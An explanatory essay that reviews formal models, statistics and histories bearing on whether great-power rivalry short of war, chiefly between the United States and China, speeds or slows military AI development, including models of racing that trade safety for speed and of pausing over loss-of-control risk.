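# Whether great-power rivalry short of war speeds or slows military AI development

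## What the question asks and how speed is judged

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces build for themselves or adapt from civilian products, from drones that pick out targets to language models that help staff officers plan. The United States and China lead in the technology and treat each other as military competitors. Many officials and scholars assume that this rivalry speeds up the development of military AI. Others think that it slows development, or that it has little effect compared with the work of commercial firms. Economists, political scientists and historians have long had much the same dispute about battleships, nuclear weapons and missile defences, and most of the evidence comes from those cases.

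Chatham House reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure...* (2026) that investment in defence AI, and deployment of it, are accelerating around the world. This does not show that great-power rivalry is the cause, because the wars of the 2020s, better commercial models and cheaper drones could produce the same acceleration without it. An answer has to state which activity has sped up and what situation it is being compared with.

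### Rivalry, military AI and technology race

Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, reserve the word "rivals" for states that compete and also see each other as a military threat. France and Germany after 1955 do not qualify, because they still competed for leadership in Europe but neither regarded the other as a danger to its security. Israel and Lebanon do not qualify either, because Israel does not see Lebanon as a competitor. Israeli leaders may fear attacks from Lebanese territory without worrying much about the Lebanese army. The United States and the Soviet Union met both conditions during the Cold War and are the standard example. The definition rests on what leaders believe at the time, so the Soviet Union counts even though, as Colaresi and colleagues acknowledge, it was arguably a much weaker competitor than it looked. This emphasis on belief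 suits a study of weapons programmes, because ministries set budgets by what they believe about the other side.

Scholars disagree about whether a rivalry must include armed clashes, as *Perceptions of Rivalry* explains. The US Army War College's *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* describes rivals as states that fight serial wars, hot or cold. The question therefore specifies rivalry "short of war", meaning sustained military and political competition between great powers that are not fighting each other directly. This is close to what the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Concept for Competing*, call strategic competition, "a persistent and long-term struggle" that need not involve armed conflict between the adversaries. The definition includes the Cold War, even though Washington and Moscow fought proxy wars for decades.

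Military AI is harder to define. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition of AI, and it counts everything from decision support to functions inside weapons as military uses. One example is the HX-2, an AI strike drone that the German company Helsing makes and that the German armed forces displayed in February 2026. A less obvious example is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) that a headquarters uses to sort intelligence reports, and that may also have civilian uses such as drafting insurance letters.

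A technology race is a competition to develop a new weapon first, such as the American and Soviet efforts to build a hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. The state ahead in such a race is the leader and the state behind it is the laggard. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington called this kind of race qualitative and distinguished it from a quantitative race, in which states compete to own more of an existing weapon. Writers on AI often blur the two. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses the race for AI that matches people across most tasks, but its editors let each contributor decide what "race" meant. They also pointed to an article in which Colin Kahl and one of the editors, Jim Mitre, count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

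### Three stages at which to judge speed

"Faster development" can refer to investment, invention or fielding. Investment is the money governments and firms commit. Invention is the technical result, such as a model that recognises camouflaged vehicles or an algorithm that lets drones fly as a group. Fielding means that forces have working systems and know how to use them.

Rivalry can raise research spending without putting a new system into service. In the early 1980s the United States began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, uses the programme to explain why superpowers compete for technological superiority: a working shield might have made the Soviet nuclear arsenal much less valuable and left the United States dominant. Spending on it therefore made sense even if success was unlikely.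 The research budget would show that rivalry greatly accelerated development, even though the United States never completed the shield.

Fielding dates can also mislead, because a ministry can bring a delivery date forward by testing less. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, but Scharre fears that competition over AI could have the same effect. The definition of fielding therefore requires a working system, so one that arrives early and then fails does not count as fielded early.

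### Faster than what

Whether rivalry speeds or slows military AI development depends on the counterfactual, the situation it is compared with, which could be calm, cooperation or war. Suppose an automated targeting system would reach the armed forces after fifteen years of calm, ten years of rivalry or four years of war. Rivalry then brings the system forward by five years compared with calm but delays it by six compared with war.

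Calm means that states do not see each other as military threats, even if they compete, as with France and Germany since 1955. Armed forces still do research and modernise in calm periods. Michael Wallace, whose 1979 definition of an arms race Scharre adopts, put ordinary growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, compared with more than 10 percent in an arms race. A fair test therefore attributes to rivalry only the development beyond ordinary modernisation.

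Whether rivalry looks fast or slow compared with cooperation depends on what states cooperate on. Rivalry will look fast next to an agreement not to develop a weapon, but it may well look slow next to shared research and free trade in chips. Rivalry and cooperation also overlap in practice. *Competition Continuum* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) describes relations between states as a mixture of cooperation, competition below armed conflict, and armed conflict. In its example, the United States contests freedom of navigation with China while working with it against piracy. Two rivals might similarly sign an agreement on one use of AI and compete hard over the rest.

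According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a state of war justifies spending, hardship and risk "far beyond what would normally be acceptable", whereas competition short of war is less intense, lasts longer and does not suit a state that needs quick results. On that account, military AI should develop more slowly in a year of rivalry than in a year of war. Rivalry can still produce more progress in total, because it may last forty years and few great-power wars last longer than six.

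### Three common answers

The most common answer is that rivalry speeds up military AI development because states fear falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and consider the result dangerous. They write that a race "would speed up the development of military AI" and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, treats the same acceleration as a goal. In January 2026 he announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" (Peter Quaranto, *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*). Both sides have in mind a process of action and reaction, in which one state speeds up its programme in response to what it believes the other is doing. After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers with its R1 model, the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares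 warned in *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* that further Chinese progress could speed up American military work and set off this kind of feedback loop.

A second camp holds that rivalry slows development. Secrecy keeps researchers from learning from one another. Export controls, which legally limit sales of goods such as advanced chips to a rival, deprive the rival of parts and the seller of customers, and both sides spend money on duplicate or useless projects. The analyst Paul Triolo makes the argument about trade and waste in his 2025 essay on the American-Chinese race, "A costly illusion of control", though he applies it more to AI in general than to weapons. Fear can also push rivals towards mutual restraint. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the AI race itself gives leading states and firms a reason to form a cartel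 that would enforce common standards and make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. They do not claim that this would slow development, so they support only part of the second camp's view.

The third answer is that rivalry makes little difference, because commercial firms set the pace. More people supply the premises for this view than defend it outright. Scharre comes closest to defending it. He compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with many civil and military uses, and observes that private companies make most of the investment and put most of it into things other than weapons. Yet he also thinks that the urge to keep up with an adversary could lead armed forces to automate more than they would like, so he cannot believe that rivalry is irrelevant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, finds that American-linked actors built and spread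 almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, firms may sometimes use talk of a race to argue for work they already wanted to do.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A person could consistently hold that rivalry raises military budgets, has little effect on the invention of frontier models, and delays the deployment of some systems by cutting off the supply of chips they need.

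### Why nobody can simply measure the effect

Military AI spending in rival and non-rival states is hard to compare because governments keep part of their military research budgets secret, and the published part rarely has a line marked "AI". For the fiscal year 2020, Scharre had to rely on an outside estimate by Bloomberg Government, which identified about $5 billion of AI-related research in the US defence budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Even if every government published a total, the totals would not be comparable. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes in a submission to the UN that some states count policing, border control and disaster relief among military roles, while others count only the battlefield.

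Counting AI systems instead of money requires deciding what qualifies as one. A navy can list its destroyers, but an old missile may receive target-recognition software in an update that outsiders cannot see. The US Defense Department's definition, which the National Institute for Public Policy quotes, covers any machine that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns. Read literally, it includes some cruise missiles of the 1980s.

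Diplomats have the same trouble defining the narrower class of autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how states at the Geneva talks on these weapons argued in 2025 over the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the working definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, and warned that without "identify" it might include guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The word could determine whether whole classes of existing weapons count as autonomous, and states have an interest in the result.

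Inspection would not help much, because civil and military AI often work in the same way. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that verifying a limit on military AI would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. A researcher would need much the same access to make a reliable count. Even a reliable count would not measure quality, and Rendall and colleagues say that current assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Project Ploughshares expects armed forces to test more of these systems as competition grows, and to disclose little about the tests.

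Even perfect figures would not show how fast military AI would have developed without the rivalry. Relations between Washington and Beijing soured in the same decade that modern AI became useful, so there is no earlier calm period with comparable technology. Comparing tense years with quiet ones partly addresses this, since the intensity of a rivalry varies over time, as Colaresi and colleagues stress. But weapons programmes take years, so equipment that arrives in a quiet year may result from an earlier scare.

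Researchers therefore work with indirect evidence. Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for AI. Statistical studies can show average patterns across many states and firms, but they seldom separate rivalry from everything that comes with it. Histories of past programmes and wars can show what officials feared and then did, but not what the same officials would have done without a rival. Current records can show what the United States and China are buying, but not why.

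## What formal models of weapons races predict

Koubi's *Military Technology Races* contains the formal model that bears most directly on pace, because it lets each state choose how hard to work on a weapon. Most models of AI races hold each side's research capacity fixed and examine how much risk it will accept. Koubi derives the model's predictions from assumptions about what states want and what research costs, and compares those predictions with the American and Soviet missile programmes of the Cold War.

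### Effort and spending in Koubi's race

In one formal model, two states compete to develop a new weapon. Each passes through three stages, from no progress to an intermediate result to a finished weapon. Each state chooses a level of effort, p. Higher effort tends to bring its next breakthrough sooner, though money cannot guarantee one. On average, a state waits two units of time for a breakthrough at p = 0.5 and four at p = 0.25. Each state can see the other's progress, and both adjust their effort as the race develops.

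Koubi's cost function is c(p) = 4p³, so a state that doubles its effort spends eight times as much. Such a steep increase is plausible if a country has a limited number of good scientists and promising ideas, because extra money then goes to weaker ones. Each state weighs the cost against the value it places on the possible outcomes, above all W, the value of winning.

For one benchmark set of payoffs, Koubi gives the effort a state would choose in each of four positions. The other two columns follow from the cost function.

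| Position | Effort, p | Spending, 4p³ | Value of more effort, 12p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied at the start | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Leading | 0.48 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Behind | 0.62 | 0.95 | 4.6 |
| Tied near the end | 0.57 | 0.74 | 3.9 |

The last column uses the standard economic assumption that a state keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. When total cost is 4p³, the cost of a little more effort is 12p² (the derivative). The effort a state chooses in each position therefore shows how much it values faster progress there, and the laggard values it most.

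In this model, the laggard spends slightly more than twice as much as the leader, which fits the common view that fear of falling behind drives weapons programmes. But the laggard's effort is only 29 percent higher than the leader's, so the two sides differ much less in their pace of invention than in their spending.

With Koubi's numbers, the first weapon also arrives sooner when the rivals are tied than when one leads. Suppose the front-runner needs one more breakthrough. If the rivals are tied, each works at a rate of 0.57, so their combined rate is 1.14 and the first weapon takes an average of 1/1.14, or about 0.88 units of time. If one state leads, the leader works at 0.48 and the laggard at 0.62, so their combined rate is 1.10 and the next breakthrough takes about 0.91 units. In 56 percent of cases, the laggard makes that breakthrough and ties the race, which then takes another 0.88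 units on average. The expected total is 0.91 + (0.56 × 0.88), or about 1.40 units, so the tied race finishes about 37 percent sooner. If time is counted in separate rounds, with both states able to succeed in the same round, the tied race takes 1.23 rounds and the race with a leader takes 1.74, a difference of about 29 percent.

Combined spending is similar in the two races, at about 1.5 per unit of time for the tied states and about 1.4 for the leader and laggard. In the race with a leader, the state further from finishing does most of the spending. Total military research budgets could therefore be a poor guide to how soon a weapon will appear.

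### Why the laggard gives up in a patent race

Economists usually expect the laggard in a race to slow down. Koubi adapted a model of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and the winner takes the whole prize. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) proves that when two firms in such a race each need two breakthroughs, the leader always works harder than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up.

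The follower's next breakthrough only ties the race. Both rivals then spend heavily, so the tied position is worth less than half the prize. If the tied position is worth less than the lowest possible cost of reaching it, the follower quits. Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with many different prizes, costs and interest rates. They never found a follower that worked harder after falling behind, although they show algebraically that this is possible.

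Koubi's cost function allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of race. Suppose Grossman and Shapiro's firms face a cost of 4p³ for working at rate p, no fixed cost and a discount rate of 0.1, and that the prize is just large enough to make tied rivals near the end work at 0.57, as in Koubi's benchmark. Under their equations, the leader works at 0.47, almost the same as Koubi's 0.48. But the laggard works at 0.36, compared with 0.62 in Koubi's model, and spends less than half as much as the leader. The race with a clear leader takes about 1.6 units of time, compared with 1.4 in Koubi's model.

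Falling behind makes progress less rewarding for a firm in a patent race, but it can make progress more urgent for a state in a weapons race. A firm that drops out writes off what it has spent and can work on another product, whereas a state that drops out still has to live with a rival that has the weapon.

Experimental evidence supports the patent model as an account of patent races. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a laboratory experiment, with players paired randomly and anonymously, in which tied players made the most effort on average, leaders made less, and followers made the least. Players in a patent race have no reason to fear the winner, so we cannot infer from this result how a frightened government would behave.

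Much of military AI may be closer to the patent case than Koubi's model allows. A state suffers little if its rival is first to automate supply depots, and it can adopt similar software later, but it might face a serious threat if its rival is first to find hidden missile submarines. Koubi's prediction about laggards is therefore plausible for submarine detection and much less so for depot software.

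### When rivals delay a weapon or never build it

In Koubi's model, rivalry does not always produce a weapon. If W, the value of winning, is zero or negative, neither state has a reason to compete. A weapon could have negative value if, for example, owning it made a nervous rival more likely to strike first in a crisis. Leaders would have to recognise this before they committed themselves, and the model assumes that they do.

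Very high costs also delay or prevent a weapon. If the 4 in the cost function became 16 and the value of faster progress stayed the same, a state would halve its effort and wait twice as long for each breakthrough. Chip restrictions may work similarly, since they raise the cost of progress for a state that cannot buy the chips, though Koubi's model does not include chips.

A credible threat of preventive attack can have the same result, because a state gains little from working on a weapon if its rival would destroy the laboratories before the weapon was ready. Such threats are hard to make credible between nuclear powers, since the attacker would risk a far larger war. They probably matter more when a great power faces a weak state than between the United States and China.

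Imitation slows the race in Koubi's model because a state gains less from being first if its rival can soon copy the weapon. Koubi states that the possibility of imitation reduces spending by about 25 percent, but the formula in the article gives about 14 percent. Because spending depends on the cube of effort, these cuts mean only about 9 percent and 5 percent less effort, respectively. So even if armed forces could easily copy one another's AI, this model would predict only a modest delay.

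### Rivalry compared with its absence

The main limit of Koubi's model is that it compares only positions within a race, not a race with calm or cooperation. Its finding that tied rivals move faster than unequal ones therefore cannot show that rivalry itself speeds up development.

Patent models come closer to that comparison. Grossman and Shapiro show that each firm responds to higher effort by its rival with higher effort of its own. Competing firms therefore spend more than they would if they chose their effort together to maximise joint profit. The example with Koubi's cost function can put numbers on this for the last step before the discovery:

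| Who is working on the last step | Effort of each | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Two laboratories that cooperate | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Two tied rivals | 0.57 | 0.9 |

A different prize or discount rate would change the size of these gaps, but the rivals would still be fastest. Part of their advantage over the single firm comes from having two teams. Two cooperating laboratories would also finish sooner than one, even though each would work less hard. The rest of the advantage comes from competition, which makes each team work nearly twice as hard as it would if the two cooperated.

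The example holds the value of the prize constant, which may understate the effect of rivalry on weapons development. A new drug is valuable whether or not another firm is looking for it, but a missile defence is worth little to a country that nobody threatens. Less rivalry might therefore slow a weapons programme by more than these figures suggest. Cooperating states might also not want to finish the weapon.

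Rivalry can also delay investment. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms deciding when to start costly research with uncertain returns. Because they cannot recover the money, each has a reason to wait and learn more. Fear of a rival weakens that reason, and in one outcome one firm starts before the other. In another, both wait longer than a single firm would, because an early start by one would set off a race that both would rather avoid. For this to happen with weapons, each state would have to see the other's first move and believe that its own restraint had kept the other from starting.

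Koubi, like Grossman and Shapiro, also assumes that each state knows where the other stands. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that this assumption can matter a great deal. In one of its models, a firm with a tiny head start drives its rival out immediately if the prize is too small to justify both firms racing to the end and the follower has no way to overtake. The follower could still win by luck, and its chances may be almost as good as the leader's, but it leaves because it expects to lose money.

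Competition returns if the follower can jump ahead. That is possible when research has several steps, since a lucky follower may complete an early step first. It is also possible when each firm learns about the other's work only after a delay, because the follower can then put in extra effort before the leader responds. As the delay shortens in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the race reverts to a monopoly. Secrecy can therefore keep a race going that perfect knowledge would end, and armed forces are secretive about AI. But the model's result also requires a follower that can quit without harm, which Koubi's laggard cannot do.

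### AI race models and the trade of safety for speed

In most models of AI races, competitors gain speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

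The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which hurts every team. The last variable is enmity, which is 0 when a team does not care who succeeds and 1 when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In one case, two teams each have a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both would choose complete safety if their enmity were zero or 0.5, but at an enmity of 1 they each cut safety to 0.5. Both scores rise by the same amount, so neither team becomes more likely to win, but the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent. With five teams at the same enmity, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80 percent.

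Unlike Koubi's model, this one includes a case without rivalry, in which enmity is zero. But teams cannot choose how much to invest. They can't hire more researchers or buy more computers, so they can get ahead only by cutting precautions. The model also leaves out calendar time. A higher score means that a team finishes before the others, and it would take a further assumption to conclude that the team finishes at an earlier date.

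If that assumption holds, rivalry makes the launch earlier and failure more likely. A failed system does not count as fielded, so half of the faster launches in the two-team example would deliver nothing usable. For ordinary weapons, the trade-off between speed and safety is probably weaker than Armstrong and colleagues assume, because soldiers will not rely on a targeting system that keeps misidentifying vehicles, and some of the work that makes it safer also makes it more useful.

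Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and performance but allow for luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent of the time if it is 10. Low decisiveness suits early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, while high decisiveness suits the refinement of a technology people already understand.

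States usually take more risks as decisiveness rises, because a small gain in performance becomes more likely to settle the race. They should therefore feel little pressure to hurry at first and more as success gets closer. In Koubi's model, effort likewise rises from 0.34 for tied states at the start to 0.57 near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a parallel in nuclear physics, where scientists published openly on fission while a bomb looked remote and began to hide their results when it looked achievable.

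How much is at stake also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a next-generation tank or fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, since losing is only slightly worse than winning. The same should hold for much of military AI. Their model predicts dangerous haste only where leaders believe a system will change the balance of power, and leaders may wrongly believe this about a frontier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

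Like Armstrong and colleagues, they fix each state's budget and assume that both states enter the race. They defend the fixed budgets by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. Their own examples fit poorly with that defence. They report that the Manhattan Project grew to take 0.4 percent of American GDP, and that NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget in the mid-1960s. Peacetime rivalries can also last for decades, long enough for states to raise their budgets. These models are therefore informative about recklessness, but they provide almost no evidence on whether rivalry increases the money and talent devoted to military AI.

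### What happens when rivals know each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. Teams that learn they are close in capability have a strong reason to reduce safety, since even a small reduction could decide the race.

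That ranking depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, public knowledge often becomes safer than private knowledge. In one of their simulations, this happens when decisiveness is below about 6. Not knowing even one's own capability remains at least as safe as private knowledge throughout, but governments cannot choose to be that ignorant.

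When rivals' capabilities are public knowledge, states that learn they are nearly level compete harder, but a state that learns it is hopelessly behind may stop taking risks. Under private knowledge, the state that believes its own capability is low takes the most risks, whether or not its rival is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to the American missile build-up after 1957, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

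Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's nuclear programme to illustrate how secrecy can prevent a race. South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed, and rivals who did not know how far it had got did not start their own programmes in response. The example fits the model, but the rivals' lack of money or reliance on outside protection could also explain why they did not respond. The researchers chose four cases to match four combinations of knowledge and distance, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

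The effect of the gap between leader and laggard also depends on hostility. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a very hostile rival may deploy it while still behind, despite the danger. Koubi's desperate laggard also hurries, but by spending money rather than accepting danger, and a government could do both.

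### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, argues that a state might stop working on superintelligence even while its rival continued, though many people assume no state would do this with a decisive technology. In the paper's model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a risk it could avoid by pausing.

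Roussel and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that losing control can be far worse than total defeat. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is worse than defeat at any enmity below 1, but never by more than the value of winning. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory, and allow it to be many times greater. Their equations give two thresholds for this harm. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses too. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races.

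For two equally capable states, the equations give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, success fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, success less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefit, success fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times that value, both pause. In between, each would rather both pause than both race, but neither wants to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust, because the outcome depends on whether each state believes the other. The table also shows that pausing becomes easier when a lead is less likely to bring victory, or when the loser of the race would still benefit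 from the technology.

Unequal capability can break the agreement. With a lead of 0.3 on the model's scale and the assumptions of the first row, the leader pauses if losing control would do any harm at all, since it will very probably win anyway. The laggard, again the less cautious side, keeps racing until that harm reaches about 3.9 times the value of a safe win.

The numbers depend heavily on the 15 percent figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers estimated the probability of very bad outcomes from AI, and they acknowledge that such estimates are uncertain. If the risk were 5 percent, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9, even after allowing for the smaller speed advantage that comes with taking less risk. A government that thinks its engineers can control the system would therefore have to fear the consequences much more before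 it stops.

The modeled pause also differs from a ban. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the full prize, without any risk or penalty for the delay. The states are therefore choosing between a dangerous race and a safe one, so it is not surprising that pausing can look attractive. A permanent ban would deny both states the prize, so the thresholds for it would be different.

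Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. This evidence shows that more people worry about advanced AI, but the model uses a different quantity, which is how American or Chinese leaders would weigh a loss of control against a victory over the other side. The argument also does not apply to most military AI. A faulty targeting program can kill many people, but its owner does not usually expect it to ruin both countries.

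Rivals might also avoid a race by trading. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact has no outside enforcer, so each side must gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. Stafford and Trager find that when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact holds only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports a similar bargain in which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI version would be harder to arrange, because discoveries shared for civilian use might help the laggard build the systems it had agreed to give up.

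## What statistical studies show about competition, sanctions and defence research

Military AI is too new and too secret for researchers to compare many programmes over many years, so the statistical studies cover older and mostly civil technologies. They examine whether states take up new technology faster when they compete more, whether hostile states keep technology from each other, and how much extra research a country gets when it spends more on defence research.

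### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, ask why many countries adopt many new technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They argue that new technology usually harms some people, such as the owners of an older industry, who lobby their government to block it. A government that fears foreign attack or coercion has a reason to overrule them, because falling behind would leave it weaker. When that fear fades, giving in to them seems less dangerous.

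In their formal model, a government decides how strongly to support a new technology and may then have a dispute with a foreign state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If the two are close in strength, both escalate, and better technology may decide the outcome. Support therefore increases when disputes become more likely and when power is more evenly spread among states.

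To test this, Milner and Solstad collected figures on the use of twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The technologies, listed in their *Online Appendix*, include railways, telephones, tractors, computers and cash machines. They measure the speed of adoption as the yearly growth in units per person (strictly, the change in the natural logarithm), and have more than 90,000 observations. They drop a technology from the data once its use begins to fall in the country that uses it most, because otherwise a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones would appear technologically backward.

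They measure competition by how concentrated power is. Each state's share of world power, π, is the average of its shares of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. With n states in the world, the index is

SYSCON = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The measure of power concentration equals 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if a single state holds all the power. Over the two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad treat a low value as a sign of strong competition.

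Milner and Solstad's main regression relates the growth of each technology in each country to that year's index. It controls for the country's political system, its wars and civil wars, and its proximity to heavy users of the technology. The coefficient on the index is −0.336, so a fall of one standard deviation (0.04) is associated with growth about 1.3 percentage points faster. Average growth is 4.26 percent a year, and the predicted rate after such a fall is 5.6 percent, or about 31 percent faster. The number of telephones per person, for instance, would double in about 12 years instead of 16.

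The regression has 82,567 observations, but this overstates the evidence because the index has only one value per year, so Swedish tractors and Brazilian telephones in 1950 share the same figure. Milner and Solstad therefore also average over all countries and technologies, which leaves 188 yearly observations. The coefficient is then −0.352, and the index alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the world's pace of adoption. Controlling for the average level of democracy shrinks the coefficient to −0.225, so part of the simple correlation may reflect other long-run political change. In a version that also uses the previous year's pace of adoption, the immediate effect is only −0.066, with a wide margin of error. If the change in concentration lasts, this effect builds up over several years to roughly the original size.

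Such a correlation could also arise if new technology changed the balance of power. Milner and Solstad check the order of events with Granger tests, which measure whether one series' past helps predict another series beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Past concentration helps predict adoption, whether they use one year of history or up to four, but past adoption does not help predict concentration. With one year of history, the test statistic is 17.7 for concentration predicting adoption and 0.8 for the reverse, and values above about 3.8 are significant by the usual standard.

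These tests make reverse causation less likely over a few years, though a third factor could still affect concentration first and adoption later. Recovery from a world war is an obvious possibility, but the link remains when Milner and Solstad account for the five years after each world war. It also remains when they remove steel and energy from the power shares, since both figures partly reflect how much modern technology a country already uses.

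Sweden's railways are an example of how the pressure might work. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private projects had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853, parliament approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. Politicians had known for some time that railways could move troops, so the war made building them more urgent without changing the technical case. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government revenue on railway construction.

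Sweden did not fight in the Crimean War, so it acted under threat rather than under attack, but the great powers around it were at war with one another. The case therefore supports the idea that fear speeds adoption, but it is weaker evidence about fear caused by great-power rivalry short of war.

### Adoption is easier to explain than invention

Milner and Solstad study the use of technology that already exists, usually in another country. Foreign technology accounts for around 90 percent or more of the productivity growth that most countries get from technology. But the United States and China may have nobody to copy in AI, because they are at the frontier.

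Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for the twenty technologies they studied. This is weak evidence that competition has no influence on invention, because a sample of twenty inventions over two centuries could reveal only a very large effect. Still, the result means that their evidence for faster adoption cannot be assumed to apply to invention.

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor makes a stronger claim, which Milner and Solstad discuss at length. He argues that governments promote innovation when they fear foreign military or economic threats more than they fear the domestic groups that would lose from change, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". In 2016 he concluded that competition between states, rather than any particular domestic institution or policy, causes innovation. His thesis can explain why two countries with similar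 institutions innovate at different rates, a question Milner and Solstad do not try to answer.

Taylor's thesis depends on the balance between foreign and domestic danger in each country. The concentration index cannot test this because it has the same value for every country in a given year. Milner and Solstad also use one measure of local threat, which combines the military spending of a country's neighbours with that of the great powers, weighted by distance. Doubling this measure is associated with adoption that is faster by at most about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is slight support for creative insecurity, and it concerns adoption, whereas Taylor writes mainly about innovation.

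The argument about domestic opposition may still apply to the fielding of military AI. Officers whose careers depend on crewed aircraft may resist drones that would replace them, much as Swedish landowners resisted railways. A foreign rival could make it easier for ministers to overrule those officers, even if it did not improve the drones' software.

The comparison is also limited because almost all the technologies studied are civil, though many have military uses. Milner and Solstad expected competition to matter less for televisions and cash machines, which are of little help in a confrontation. When they dropped these two, the estimated effect grew by about 20 percent, as their theory predicts. This suggests that military usefulness strengthens the effect, but trucks and electricity still differ greatly from targeting software. A ministry can buy a truck on the open market and does not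 need to keep its design secret.

### The two-power problem

The concentration index gives a misleading picture of a rivalry between two superpowers. Its formula yields the following scores for three imaginary worlds of 100 states:

| Distribution of power | Index |
|---|---|
| Two states with 25 percent each, the rest equal | 0.34 |
| One state with 35 percent, the rest equal | 0.34 |
| Five states with 10 percent each, the rest equal | 0.21 |

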